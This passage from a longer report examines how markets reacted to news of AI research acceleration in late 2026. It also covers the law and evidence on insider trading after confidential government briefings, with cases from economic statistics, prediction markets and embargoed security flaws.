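METR published its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration on 5 November, the worst day for American shares since April 2025. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *民主党拿下参众两院多数引发AI数据中心监管担忧，纳指跌5.52%* (2026) reports that Nvidia closed down 9.18% and the S&P 500 closed down 4.36%. With a beta of 2, Nvidia would have been expected to fall 8.72%, so its abnormal return was about −0.5%. With a beta of 1.5, the abnormal return was −2.6%, still within the ordinary daily noise assumed for the DeepSeek example. An index of chip shares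 fell 12.25%, so Nvidia did better than most of its peers.

Most reports blamed the Nasdaq's fall on the midterm elections two days earlier, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) described fears of tougher scrutiny and of delays to data centres, and worries about how companies would pay for them.

The timing fits this explanation. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI wipeout erases post-election rally* (2026), the S&P 500 was already down more than 3% and Nvidia more than 7% by late morning, on a second day of losses for chip shares. Scripps News's version of the Associated Press story about METR's findings is time-stamped 3:15 p.m. New York time. Between late morning and the close, Nvidia lost roughly two more percentage points and the S&P 500 roughly one, which is about what one would expect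 from a stock with a beta of 2.

Some traders may have read METR's page before the news agencies did. But nobody appears to have published a measurement of how markets reacted to the assessment, or to Anthropic's statement on 10 November that it had met its acceleration threshold.

Investors may still have cared about the news, because an effect of 1% or 2% would be undetectable on a day like 5 November. The S&P 500 also contains Nvidia and other large AI companies, so a shock to AI moves the index itself, and subtracting the index removes part of the effect the study is meant to find. The company with the most at stake was also not yet publicly traded.

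### Anthropic's listing and its need for acceleration

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under the symbol ANT. It sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had estimated two days before the listing. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, although the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The sale raised about $81 billion, the most on record. The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

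The first buyers already had METR's findings and the company's threshold statement, so the offer price presumably reflected both. Nobody can tell how much they added to the price, because there was no earlier exchange price to compare it with.

After that the shares swung widely. They touched $73.85 the following week and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 3 December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported a close of $119.68, 44% above the offer price. The German report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) says investors also expected the company to join the Nasdaq 100 index soon, which would require funds that track the index to buy its shares.

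By 4 December Anthropic's shares had traded for only eleven days, too few to estimate a reliable beta. They had also risen 62% in less than two weeks, from their low to the early December close, which makes a leak hard to spot. If an official's friend had bought shares after a briefing and pushed the price up 2%, nobody could have distinguished that from ordinary movement.

Before an American company can sell shares to the public, it must file a prospectus, the S-1, which describes its business and risks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. By Mowshowitz's account, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. It also says that it will not slow down developing frontier models on its own, because a slowdown works only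 if the whole industry joins.

A prospectus is partly a sales document, but companies also use it to list every serious risk they can think of, so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one. Almost any version would include a statement that Anthropic might fall behind.

Anthropic's finances make the claim more believable. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue. Anthropic will pay them over many years and had about $131 billion in hand, but it still needs to grow a great deal.

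Anthropic's growth also seems to depend on how its models compare with others. Its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, a slowdown that Mowshowitz blames largely on a period when rival models were better. Prediction market prices implied that the news lowered Anthropic's value by about 4%.

This suggests that Anthropic needs to keep up with its rivals more than it needs any particular speed. If every developer slowed down together, Anthropic could keep its customers, though it might struggle to pay for computing power it had ordered when it expected faster progress. If OpenAI alone accelerated, Anthropic would be in trouble even if its own models were improving faster than ever. An official who learns only one developer's speed therefore lacks information about its rivals that a buyer of its shares would want. Trading on that one developer's speed may still be illegal now that the company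 is listed.

### Why AI might raise interest rates

Economists disagree about how faster AI progress would affect government bonds, which investors may hold even if they never buy technology shares. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, first posted in 2023, that it should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People have less reason to save today if they expect AI to make them much richer within ten years, or if they think it may kill them by then, so borrowers must pay them more.

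A standard model of saving puts this in a formula:

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²s²

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, and g is the expected growth of consumption. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer. δ is the yearly probability of an event that makes savings worthless, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance. The last term, in which s is the standard deviation of growth, lowers rates because people save more when growth is uncertain. If γ is 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% adds six percentage points to the interest rate, while an extra 1% yearly chance of extinction adds one.

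Chow and colleagues also compared countries and found that medium-term real interest rates were higher where people expected faster growth and where faster growth followed. They took the low long-term rates of early 2023 as a sign that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

### What bond yields did around model releases

In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured how yields on American government bonds changed from 30 trading days before major AI model releases to 30 trading days after. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid. They used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. To check whether the changes could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same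 years.

Yields fell on both ordinary and inflation-protected bonds. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks after the release. Even a fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in ten years by about 1%, in one of the largest markets in the world.

The evidence for all 30 releases together is moderate. With a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates would produce such a result about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time in the longer window. The result is stronger for the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their median date for general AI, with figures of 0.7% and 4%. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13 releases.

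Other news could explain some of this. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day in March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when investors were rushing into safe bonds. But Andrews and Farboodi got similar results when they left out any one date, and results in the same direction when they left out any two or three. They also tested dates of central bank meetings and economic data releases, and the falls around the good-news releases still stood out for long-term bonds.

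This seems to contradict what Chow and colleagues predict, but their model can produce falling yields if investors learned from each release that consumption would grow more slowly or that an extreme outcome was less likely. To explain the average fall in yields per release, expected annual growth would have to fall by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the calculation sets γ at 2. Over 30 releases, expected annual growth would have to fall by almost 1.5 points, which is very hard to believe when investors were paying record prices for technology shares.

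Reduced fear of extinction can't be the whole explanation either, because it would have raised the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds due on the same date by the same proportion. Ordinary bonds gained more at long maturities, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation in the distant future.

Economists have proposed several ways good news about growth could lower yields. Caleb Maresca suggests that AI may enrich people who own shares while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to earn less. Ricardo Caballero argues that the winners will be wealthy people who save most of their gains, partly in bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this last idea, because the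 price of insurance against an American default barely moved around the releases.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, whose weights anyone can download. If investors think closed models will concentrate profits and open ones will spread them, this pattern fits Maresca's and Caballero's explanations better than it fits a simple fall in expected growth.

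Yields also began to fall early, about 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks are one possible cause of this pre-announcement drift. METR had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, and the British and American safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. But the drift could also come from developers advertising their upcoming models, or from rumours that circulate openly. Bond trading volumes did not change around the releases, which is weak evidence against large secret trades. The drift is an average over many releases, so it can't show that anyone traded on any particular one.

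November 2026 is a bad month to look for the same effect. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026) reported on 18 November that traders saw about a 95% chance that the US Federal Reserve would raise its rate by a quarter of a percentage point in December. A change in that expectation could easily hide a movement of a tenth of a point caused by AI.

### Who would gain and who would lose

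Confirmed acceleration could benefit the developer, since better models should attract customers and Anthropic's business plan assumes them, but it could also bring regulation or a demand to stop. Anthropic's shares jumped when it paused the release of a model, so investors have not treated speed as simply good. The effect would probably depend on whether the news came with a government's plan to respond.

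The news would be good for rivals if acceleration seemed available to everyone and bad if it seemed limited to one company. OpenAI doesn't plan to list until 2027, so its shares don't yet trade on an exchange. Alphabet, Google's parent, is listed, but it both competes with Anthropic and owns part of it, so the two effects on its share price would partly cancel out.

Chipmakers might sell more if every laboratory rushed to run automated researchers, or less if those researchers found ways to train models with fewer chips, the fear behind the DeepSeek fall. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement in Nvidia's shares around model releases. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reported that the shares fell 14% on 20 November 2026, which took their loss since 6 October to 47.5%. In those weeks METR confirmed the acceleration, and Nvidia reported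 that its quarterly revenue had doubled. Someone who had known both facts in advance and bought Nvidia shares on 6 October would have lost nearly half their money by 20 November.

Software stocks have the clearest record of falling on AI news, at least on the first day. Acceleration would mean agents could replace software companies' products sooner, although it would also cut the cost of writing software. Cybersecurity stocks are harder to predict because stronger attackers can make a security product obsolete or lead customers to buy more of it. These stocks fell when Mythos leaked, but EconoTimes reported that some rose in December, when investors were considering AI's advances against encryption.

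Bondholders would gain if markets reacted as they have to model releases, and lose if Chow and colleagues are right. The two reactions could follow different kinds of news. A new model is a small step, but a government's warning that AI research is running at several times its old speed might convince investors that very fast growth, or disaster, was close enough to affect their savings.

A trader who can't guess the direction can still buy options that pay out if prices move a long way up or down. The VIX, an index based on the price of options on the S&P 500, rose almost 70% on 5 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026). Someone who had bought such options the day before would probably have profited, whatever caused the fall. A private secretary who knew only that a startling announcement was due on Thursday could make this kind of trade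 without understanding AI.

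## Trading by people who receive official information early

Nobody has a record of who traded after a confidential briefing on AI, but releases of economic statistics are a good substitute to study. Governments publish the statistics at a fixed time, some officials and journalists see them beforehand, and markets react within seconds. If prices regularly move before the release in the direction the statistics would push them, somebody may be trading on early access to the figures.

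### Drift before economic statistics

Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues (2017), in *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News*, looked for such movements around 30 kinds of American economic announcement between 2008 and 2014. They used the prices of futures (contracts to buy or sell later at a price fixed now) on share indexes and government bonds. Twenty of the announcements moved markets. For nine of those, prices began to move in the right direction about half an hour before the announcement, and this drift made up about 40% of the total price change.

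Leaks would explain this, but so would skill, since some traders forecast official figures better than others and some buy private data, such as satellite images, that help predict them. Kurov and colleagues found stronger drift before announcements with less secure release procedures, which suggests leaks, but those announcements may also have differed in other ways.

Britain provided a better test when it changed the rules for the same statistics. Ministers, their advisers and other officials used to receive market-sensitive figures 24 hours before publication, so that ministers could prepare their comments. More than 100 people saw some of the figures. For GDP, the list grew from 10 or 11 people in 2006–2009 to 39 in 2011 and about 50 in 2015–2017. The Office for National Statistics ended this access on 1 July 2017, with rare exceptions, and the Bank of England did the same for its own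 statistics later that month.

Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, compared the pound's movements against the dollar before and after the change, from 2012 to 2019. For each announcement they calculated the surprise:

surprise = (published figure − median forecast) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of past surprises, which puts inflation and retail sales on the same scale. The study then measured how far the pound moved per unit of surprise in the 90 minutes before publication and the five minutes after. Traders who haven't seen the figures can't react to a surprise before publication, so any regular movement in the direction of the surprise during that time is drift.

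Four of the official statistics moved the pound. Before July 2017, three of them (consumer prices, retail sales and industrial production) showed drift before publication, averaging 42% of the total movement. A typical surprise in retail sales, for example, moved the pound by about 0.22%, of which 0.10% came before publication. Two private business surveys, which no official saw early, also moved the pound but showed no drift.

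After officials lost their early access, the drift shrank by about 94%. The reaction at publication grew by 32%, as one would expect if some of the news had previously leaked early. Reactions to the private surveys weakened over the same period, so a general change in the market doesn't explain the result. Kurov and colleagues also found that the drift did not change after the 2016 Brexit referendum. Their data after the change in access cover only 30 months, and they don't claim to have proved that officials leaked. But traders who relied on better forecasting or satellite data would not have lost their advantage in July 2017, so leaks are by far the most likely explanation.

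The study doesn't show how many people leaked. Suppose that 100 people saw each figure and that one release in four leaked (an invented share). The earlier leak-probability formula would give each person about a 0.29% chance of leaking each release. That is nearly three times the 0.1% a month in the worked example, even though officials held a figure for only a day. But one habitual leaker could have produced the same drift. There was no statistically significant drift before GDP releases, although about 50 people were on the list to see them early, so the length of a list is a poor guide to whether somebody on it will leak.

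### Why traders waited until the last half hour

Although officials had the British figures a day ahead, the drift became clear only about 30 minutes before publication. Kurov and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which an informed trader's benefit is

μ − ½ρσ²t

where μ is the expected profit, ρ is the trader's dislike of risk, σ is now the volatility of the price, and t is the time until publication. A trader who buys a day early risks losing money on unrelated news, so it pays to wait. It doesn't pay to wait until the last second, because a large order in a hurry pushes up the price the trader has to pay. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (2016) gives another reason to wait: informed traders can hide more easily when the market is busy.

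Information from a briefing on AI acceleration usually has no publication date, so t is long and unknown. If a share's ordinary daily movements have a standard deviation of 3%, as in the Nvidia example, the standard deviation over three months (63 trading days) is about 24%. An official who expected the news to move the share by 5% would be taking a large risk for a small expected gain. The official would also have to guess the direction, which is much harder for AI acceleration than for retail sales. The British results are therefore a better guide to cases where a government tells its allies on Monday about an announcement due on Thursday than to cases where it shares a secret with no release date.

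### Trading during Federal Reserve embargoes

Journalists also receive official information early. The US Federal Reserve used to give news agencies its interest-rate decisions under embargo so that they could prepare their stories. Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016), in *Can information be locked up?*, found that the balance of buying and selling in S&P 500 futures during these embargoes matched the direction of the surprise the Fed was about to announce.

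In a 2014 version of the paper, Bernile and colleagues estimated the total profits at between $4.5 million and $210.5 million across the markets and announcements they examined. The top of that range is almost 47 times the bottom, so market data can show that somebody traded early but not how much they made.

Bernile and colleagues found no such trading before the embargoes began, when Fed staff already knew the decision. This suggests that the information leaked through the press arrangements and not through Fed staff, but a Fed insider would also have had good reason to wait for the last few minutes. They also found no early trading while journalists were in lockups (rooms they may not leave or communicate from before publication) for jobs, producer price and GDP figures, so news agencies can evidently hold valuable information for a short time without a detectable leak. Even so, one journalist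 used a phone in the Labor Department's lockup, and media companies had installed equipment there that officials couldn't check.

### The soldier who bet on Maduro's capture

Market studies find trading patterns but do not identify the people responsible. The most prominent recent prosecution involves a prediction market, where people buy contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. A price of 8 cents on a $1 contract means traders put the chance of the event at roughly 8%.

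Gannon Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army's special forces, helped plan and carry out the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Prosecutors allege that he used classified knowledge of the operation to place 13 bets on the prediction market Polymarket, including on whether Maduro would be out by 31 January. According to ABC News' *New Pentagon directive bans troops from using nonpublic info to bet* (2026), he staked more than $32,500 between 30 December and 2 January, most of it hours before the first missiles fell on Caracas. He allegedly won more than $400,000. If he held the contracts until they paid out, he paid an average of about 8 cents for each.

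The Justice Department charged Van Dyke on 23 April with crimes including unlawful use of government information, theft of that information, wire fraud and commodities fraud. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, also sued him. He has pleaded not guilty.

His lawyers mainly dispute that the bets broke the law. Commodities law applies only if the contracts were "swaps", financial contracts that the defence argues must be directly connected to an economic outcome. At a hearing on 7 October, one of his lawyers told the court, "This is gambling, not hedging" (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). Judge Margaret Garnett asked the lawyer to consider Venezuela's oil wealth. Prosecutors argued that contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic" (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says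 the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*).

The defence also argued that the wire fraud had no victim, since nobody could work out whom Van Dyke should repay. Garnett seemed unconvinced, and said the core of the alleged crime was an official's use of confidential information. Prosecutors had made much the same point in August, describing the case as ordinary insider trading by someone who had promised to keep a secret (ABC News, *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal*, 2026).

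Another defence argument matters more for a briefing. ABC Audio's *Tentative trial date set for soldier* (2026) reported that Van Dyke's lawyer, Mark Geragos, told the court in June that prosecutors would have to prove who was in the White House Situation Room and who decided to capture Maduro. A government that prosecutes an official for trading on a secret may have to reveal part of the secret in court. Much of the secret in Van Dyke's case was public after the raid, but a government that wanted its briefing to stay confidential would have a stronger reason not to prosecute.

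On 1 December, Van Dyke's lawyers told Garnett that prosecutors had no apparent evidence linking the alleged crimes to New York, and therefore had no right to try him there. His trial was still due to start on 7 December, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026). It would be the first American trial for insider trading on a prediction market.

In a case more closely connected to AI companies, New York prosecutors accused a Google employee in May of using the company's secrets to win over $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to ABC Audio.

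### How a bet can reveal a secret

On 20 October, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent a memo forbidding Pentagon staff to bet on prediction markets with non-public information, whether classified or not. Violators risk administrative punishment or criminal charges. Hegseth wrote that "our enemies watch movements in these markets", and that anyone who makes a financial transaction on a military outcome creates a signal.

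Suppose a contract pays $1 if the US government confirms by the end of January that AI research has doubled in speed. Sellers offer 100,000 contracts at 8 cents, another 100,000 at 12 cents and many more at 20 cents. A briefed official who spends $33,000 buys all the contracts at the two lower prices and about 65,000 at 20 cents. The price more than doubles in minutes, and anyone watching the market can see it.

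Suppose a foreign analyst had put the chance of an announcement at 8%, and thinks such a jump is five times as likely when an announcement is coming as when one isn't. By Bayes' rule, the analyst should now put the chance at about 30%, even without knowing who placed the bet. Polymarket also records trades on a public blockchain, so a watcher can see whether the money came from a new account that has bet on nothing else.

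Most price jumps have innocent causes, and a small bet in a busy market leaves no visible trace. But prediction markets on specific events often have few trades, so a small bet can stand out. A bet that an announcement will come by 31 January also reveals the subject and the deadline, whereas a purchase of Nvidia shares of the same size could have many explanations.

Hegseth also argued that a bet warps judgement, because an official with money on the date of a strike has an interest in that date. An official who bet on a confidential briefing would similarly have an interest in making it public. If the bet was that Washington would confirm the acceleration by the end of the month, the official would lose the money if the secret held, and could call a reporter to provoke a confirmation.

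The memo followed months of suspicion. In March the White House warned staff against insider trading, amid well-timed trades in prediction markets and oil futures related to the war with Iran. CNN's *White House warns staff against insider trading on prediction markets* noted that no public evidence linked White House officials to the trades. In April several new Polymarket accounts made hundreds of thousands of dollars by betting on a ceasefire just before President Trump announced it. Trading on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi reached $23.8 billion that month, up from $1.8 billion a year earlier.

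The CFTC considers contracts about terrorism, assassination or war to carry "extraordinary information leakage risks", according to a proposal quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026). A contract on the speed of AI research doesn't obviously fit any of those categories. A draft defence bill would go further than Hegseth's memo by banning service members and Pentagon civilians from betting on global events at all, according to Scripps News' *Bill seeks ban on prediction market bets by service members*. Neither the memo nor the bill applies to a foreign ministry.

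### American law and the foreign official

Suppose the British foreign secretary's private secretary writes up an American briefing and buys Anthropic shares the next morning. American law treats this mainly as a question of fraud. Under Rule 10b-5, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) general anti-fraud rule, trading on a secret is illegal only if the trader breaches a duty of trust. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court accepted that traders can owe this duty to the source of the information, so they need not work for the company whose shares they trade.

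The private secretary owes such a duty to the British government, and probably to Washington too if the briefing came with a promise of confidentiality. But a promise to keep information confidential may not include a promise not to trade on it. A Texas judge dismissed an SEC case against the investor Mark Cuban on that ground in 2009. An appeals court revived the case without deciding that question, and a jury later cleared Cuban. A government that briefs another therefore has reason to ask for both promises.

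The information must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. "AI research is speeding up" would probably fail this test by December 2026, because everybody could read it. An unpublished estimate of the speed, or the date of a government announcement, might well pass. The private secretary could still be liable for buying shares in a different company, such as Nvidia. In 2024 a California jury found Matthew Panuwat, a drug company employee, liable for insider trading because he had bought options on a similar company after learning that his employer was about to be acquired.

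The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that members of Congress and federal employees owe a duty of trust to the government and the public, and so can't trade on what they learn at work. This duty would cover the American officials who gave the briefing and their colleagues, but not the private secretary, who doesn't work for the United States.

Commodities law may reach further. In a memo to staff, the US Department of Agriculture explains that federal employees may not use material non-public information for personal gain when they buy event contracts or other derivatives. The part of the Commodity Exchange Act that bans this also forbids anyone to steal or misappropriate market-moving government information and trade on it. Lawyers call this the Eddie Murphy rule, after the film *Trading Places*, in which speculators try to profit from a stolen crop report. It could apply to a foreign official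 who bought S&P 500 futures or a Polymarket contract after a briefing, but not to one who only bought shares. If Garnett or an appeals court decides that Van Dyke's contracts were not swaps, the rule would be much weaker in prediction markets.

General fraud laws are a less certain fallback. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York overturned fraud convictions over trading on leaked plans to cut Medicare payments, because it found that the government's regulatory plans were not government property under those laws. An unpublished assessment of AI progress might not count as property either. Van Dyke would appeal to the same court, although a plan for a military raid is easier to distinguish from a plan for a regulation.

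### Regulation FD and the European rule

Regulation FD, an SEC rule from 2000, limits what listed companies can tell favoured investors. If Anthropic gives material information to a broker, a fund manager or a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, the company must also make it public. The rule doesn't apply to disclosures to someone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential.

The rule does little to restrict briefings. It doesn't govern what the US government tells the British government, because the US government is not a listed company. Anthropic can also brief foreign officials itself, because the rule doesn't cover disclosures to officials as such. A government that is also a shareholder would be a harder case. State investment funds from Singapore and Qatar invested in Anthropic in 2025, before it listed. If Anthropic briefed a ministry without a confidentiality agreement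 and expected the news to reach that country's fund, the exception for officials might not protect the company.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is stricter on traders because it doesn't require a breach of trust. Anyone who has inside information, and knows or should know that it is, may not trade on it or pass it on outside the normal course of their work. Inside information must be precise, unpublished and likely to have a significant effect on the price. A French official who overheard the briefing in a corridor and traded on it could not easily defend the trade by saying that nobody had asked for a promise of secrecy.

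The EU's highest court held in a 2015 case, *Lafonta*, that information can be precise even if the holder can't tell which way the price will move. This closed most of a possible loophole for news of AI acceleration, since nobody can be sure whether it would raise or lower a given share price. An official who bought options that pay out on any large price movement could still break the rule.

The regulation covers shares and derivatives that trade on an EU market, wherever the trader is. Shares in large American companies usually trade on German exchanges too, so it would cover them. It does not cover ordinary currency trades, and Kurov and colleagues give this lack of regulation as one reason to expect leaked statistics to affect the pound's exchange rate. Britain has kept its own version of the regulation since leaving the EU. It has also used gambling law, under which its Gambling Commission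 charged 15 people in 2025 with cheating over bets on the date of the 2024 general election.

### Jurisdiction, immunity and detection

An American court can hear a case about shares bought on Nasdaq even if the buyer is in London. The Supreme Court held in 2010 that the anti-fraud rule covers trades in securities listed on American exchanges, and other trades only if they take place in the United States. It is less clear whether the rule covers a private bet with a London dealer on Anthropic's share price. The United States would also have to get custody of the defendant, and it has an extradition treaty with Britain but not with China.

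The SEC can reach a trader's money more easily than it can reach the trader. It can ask a judge to freeze suspicious profits in an American brokerage account before it knows who owns the account, and the owner must then explain the trade or lose the money. This doesn't work if the profits are in a foreign bank or in cryptocurrency that no American company controls.

Rank also affects whether American prosecutors can charge an official, and they have the least power over some of the people most likely to be briefed. Under a 2002 ruling of the International Court of Justice, a serving foreign minister is immune from criminal prosecution in other countries' courts, even for private acts. Diplomats in Washington are also immune from American prosecution unless their own government waives it, although a civil suit over private business dealings may be possible. The private secretary in London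 has no comparable protection for a personal share purchase.

Enforcement depends on someone noticing the trades. Kurov and colleagues needed years of monthly releases to find drift in the pound, and a briefing might happen only once, so an investigator would have to look for unusual trades in individual accounts and match the account owners to people who knew about the briefing. The EU regulation requires listed companies to keep lists of insiders, but it doesn't require this of a foreign ministry that receives a briefing. If an official told a cousin, who told a friend, the friend would not be on any list of officials. American prosecutors would usually also have to show that the official benefited from the tip, even if only by giving it to a relative or friend as a gift, and that the cousin's friend knew of that benefit.

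A foreign government may refuse to help American investigators, because it would have to give them its officials' names and perhaps their messages in a case that would embarrass it. Washington might not even ask, since more people would then learn that the briefing had taken place.

### Whether a state could trade

A briefed government might itself trade on the information. American securities law defines a "person" to include governments and their agencies, so its wording allows a case against a state or its investment fund. Foreign states normally have immunity from civil suits in American courts, but not for commercial activity such as buying shares. In a 2023 case against the Turkish state bank Halkbank, the Supreme Court ruled that the main immunity statute does not protect foreign states from criminal charges, but it left open whether older legal principles do.

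The SEC would still have to show deception. A state that promised to use the information only for security planning and then told its fund to sell chip shares would arguably have deceived Washington. A state that made no such promise would have a good defence, and so would one that told Washington beforehand that it meant to trade. Under *O'Hagan*, a trader who discloses the plan to the source of the information has not deceived that source, though the trader may still have wronged somebody else. The largest obstacle is political, because a US government that wants an ally's help with AI is unlikely to sue that ally's sovereign wealth fund.

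A state can also profit without buying shares. If a finance ministry believed, as Chow and colleagues argue, that faster AI progress would raise interest rates, it could issue 30-year bonds before the news came out. The EU regulation exempts trades that member states make to manage their public debt or carry out monetary policy. The ministry would call borrowing early prudent, but the investors who bought the bonds might have paid less if they had known the reason for it.

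## Embargoed security findings, from the 2018 processor flaws to the 2026 encryption warning

Software and chip companies have long told a few outsiders about security flaws before telling the public. A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it to whoever can fix it, and everyone involved agrees to an embargo, which keeps the flaw unpublished until a set date. This is closer to a briefing on AI acceleration than most diplomatic cases are, because a private firm makes the discovery, somebody has to choose whom to tell, and investors may want to know. But an embargo ends when the fix is ready, so participants know roughly how long they must keep quiet. AI acceleration has no equivalent fix, so a briefing on it might have to stay secret indefinitely.

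### Meltdown and Spectre

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting on them early. In 2017 researchers found that a malicious program could exploit this to read passwords and other data it should not see. They named the two versions of the flaw Meltdown, which mostly affected Intel's chips, and Spectre, which affected nearly every modern processor. Jann Horn, of Google's security team Project Zero, reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The companies later planned to publish on 9 January 2018. Before then, they told operating system makers and some large cloud companies, which had to prepare fixes.

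The 2018 processor flaws became public six days early, without a deliberate leak. Developers of Linux, the free operating system that runs most servers, write their code in public. In late 2017, outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change to how the system protects its memory, with little explanation. On 26 December, an AMD engineer wrote in a public message that AMD's chips didn't need the change, and gave a reason that hinted at the flaw. The technology site The Register had reported much of the story by 2 January, and the companies published the next day. A government told in confidence about AI acceleration could similarly reveal what it knew by preparing for it.

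Later that month *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. The Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. Intel said it had meant to brief more people, including the government, but that the story broke too soon. Lenovo said a confidentiality agreement had covered what it knew, and Alibaba called any suggestion that it had told the Chinese government baseless. No evidence has emerged that anyone misused the early warning. Telling large customers first made some commercial sense, since they could protect many computers at once, but it may have let the Chinese government learn of the flaws before the US government did.

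Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, sold shares worth about $39 million on 29 November 2017, nearly six months after Google's report. He kept only the 250,000 shares that company rules required him to hold. Intel said the sale was unrelated to the flaws and followed a prearranged plan, but Krzanich had set up that plan in October, when the company already knew about them. Two senators asked for an investigation, but neither the Justice Department nor the SEC ever publicly charged him. The sale spared him little loss, because Intel's shares rose after it and then fell back to roughly his sale price once the flaws were published. Since 2023, American executives have had to wait at least 90 days before trading under a new plan, which would have delayed this sale until after the news was out.

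### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Since 2008 the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given security companies technical details of flaws shortly before Microsoft publishes the fixes. Members use the details to update their products to recognise attacks. Some members used to receive working code that demonstrated a flaw, which could also help attackers exploit it. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking such material.

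The programme came under suspicion again in 2025. At a hacking contest in Berlin that May, a Vietnamese researcher broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, and gave the company details of the flaws. Microsoft released its first fix on 8 July, but attackers had started using the flaws the day before. They went on to break into hundreds of organisations, including the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, said that Microsoft had sent details to programme members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. He thought the most likely explanation was that one of them had leaked the information.

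That remains a suspicion. The contest had already shown publicly that SharePoint could be broken into, and a skilled team might have found the same flaws on its own. Even so, Microsoft changed its rules in August. It stopped sending demonstration code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, and instead gave them a written description when the fix came out. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws within 48 hours.

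This was a sensible test because it didn't require Microsoft to find the leaker. A company that obeys a law requiring it to report every flaw to its government will pass on the secret almost every time, however honest its staff are, so the small leak rates in the earlier examples don't apply to it. A government that plans to brief another on acceleration could likewise check whether the recipient's laws require such reporting before it considers the recipient's character.

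### What the AI companies found in 2026

The encryption warning of December 2026 involved the same developers, American government and ally as the simple briefing imagined at the start. It is also very recent; by 6 December, reporters had been following it closely for about a week, and much of the inside account came from unnamed sources.

Most secure connections on the internet depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, the best-known method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers that multiply to give a known number. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which websites and Bitcoin use, relies on a different problem. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve both. Nobody has built one, but NIST, the American standards agency, has approved replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. The main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use problems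 about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration and AI developers had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. American intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work.

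VandeHei writes that the secret held for months. That could mean the companies had specific weaknesses to report in the summer, or that they began with a general warning about their models and found the weaknesses in the autumn. The companies themselves mention only "recent months".

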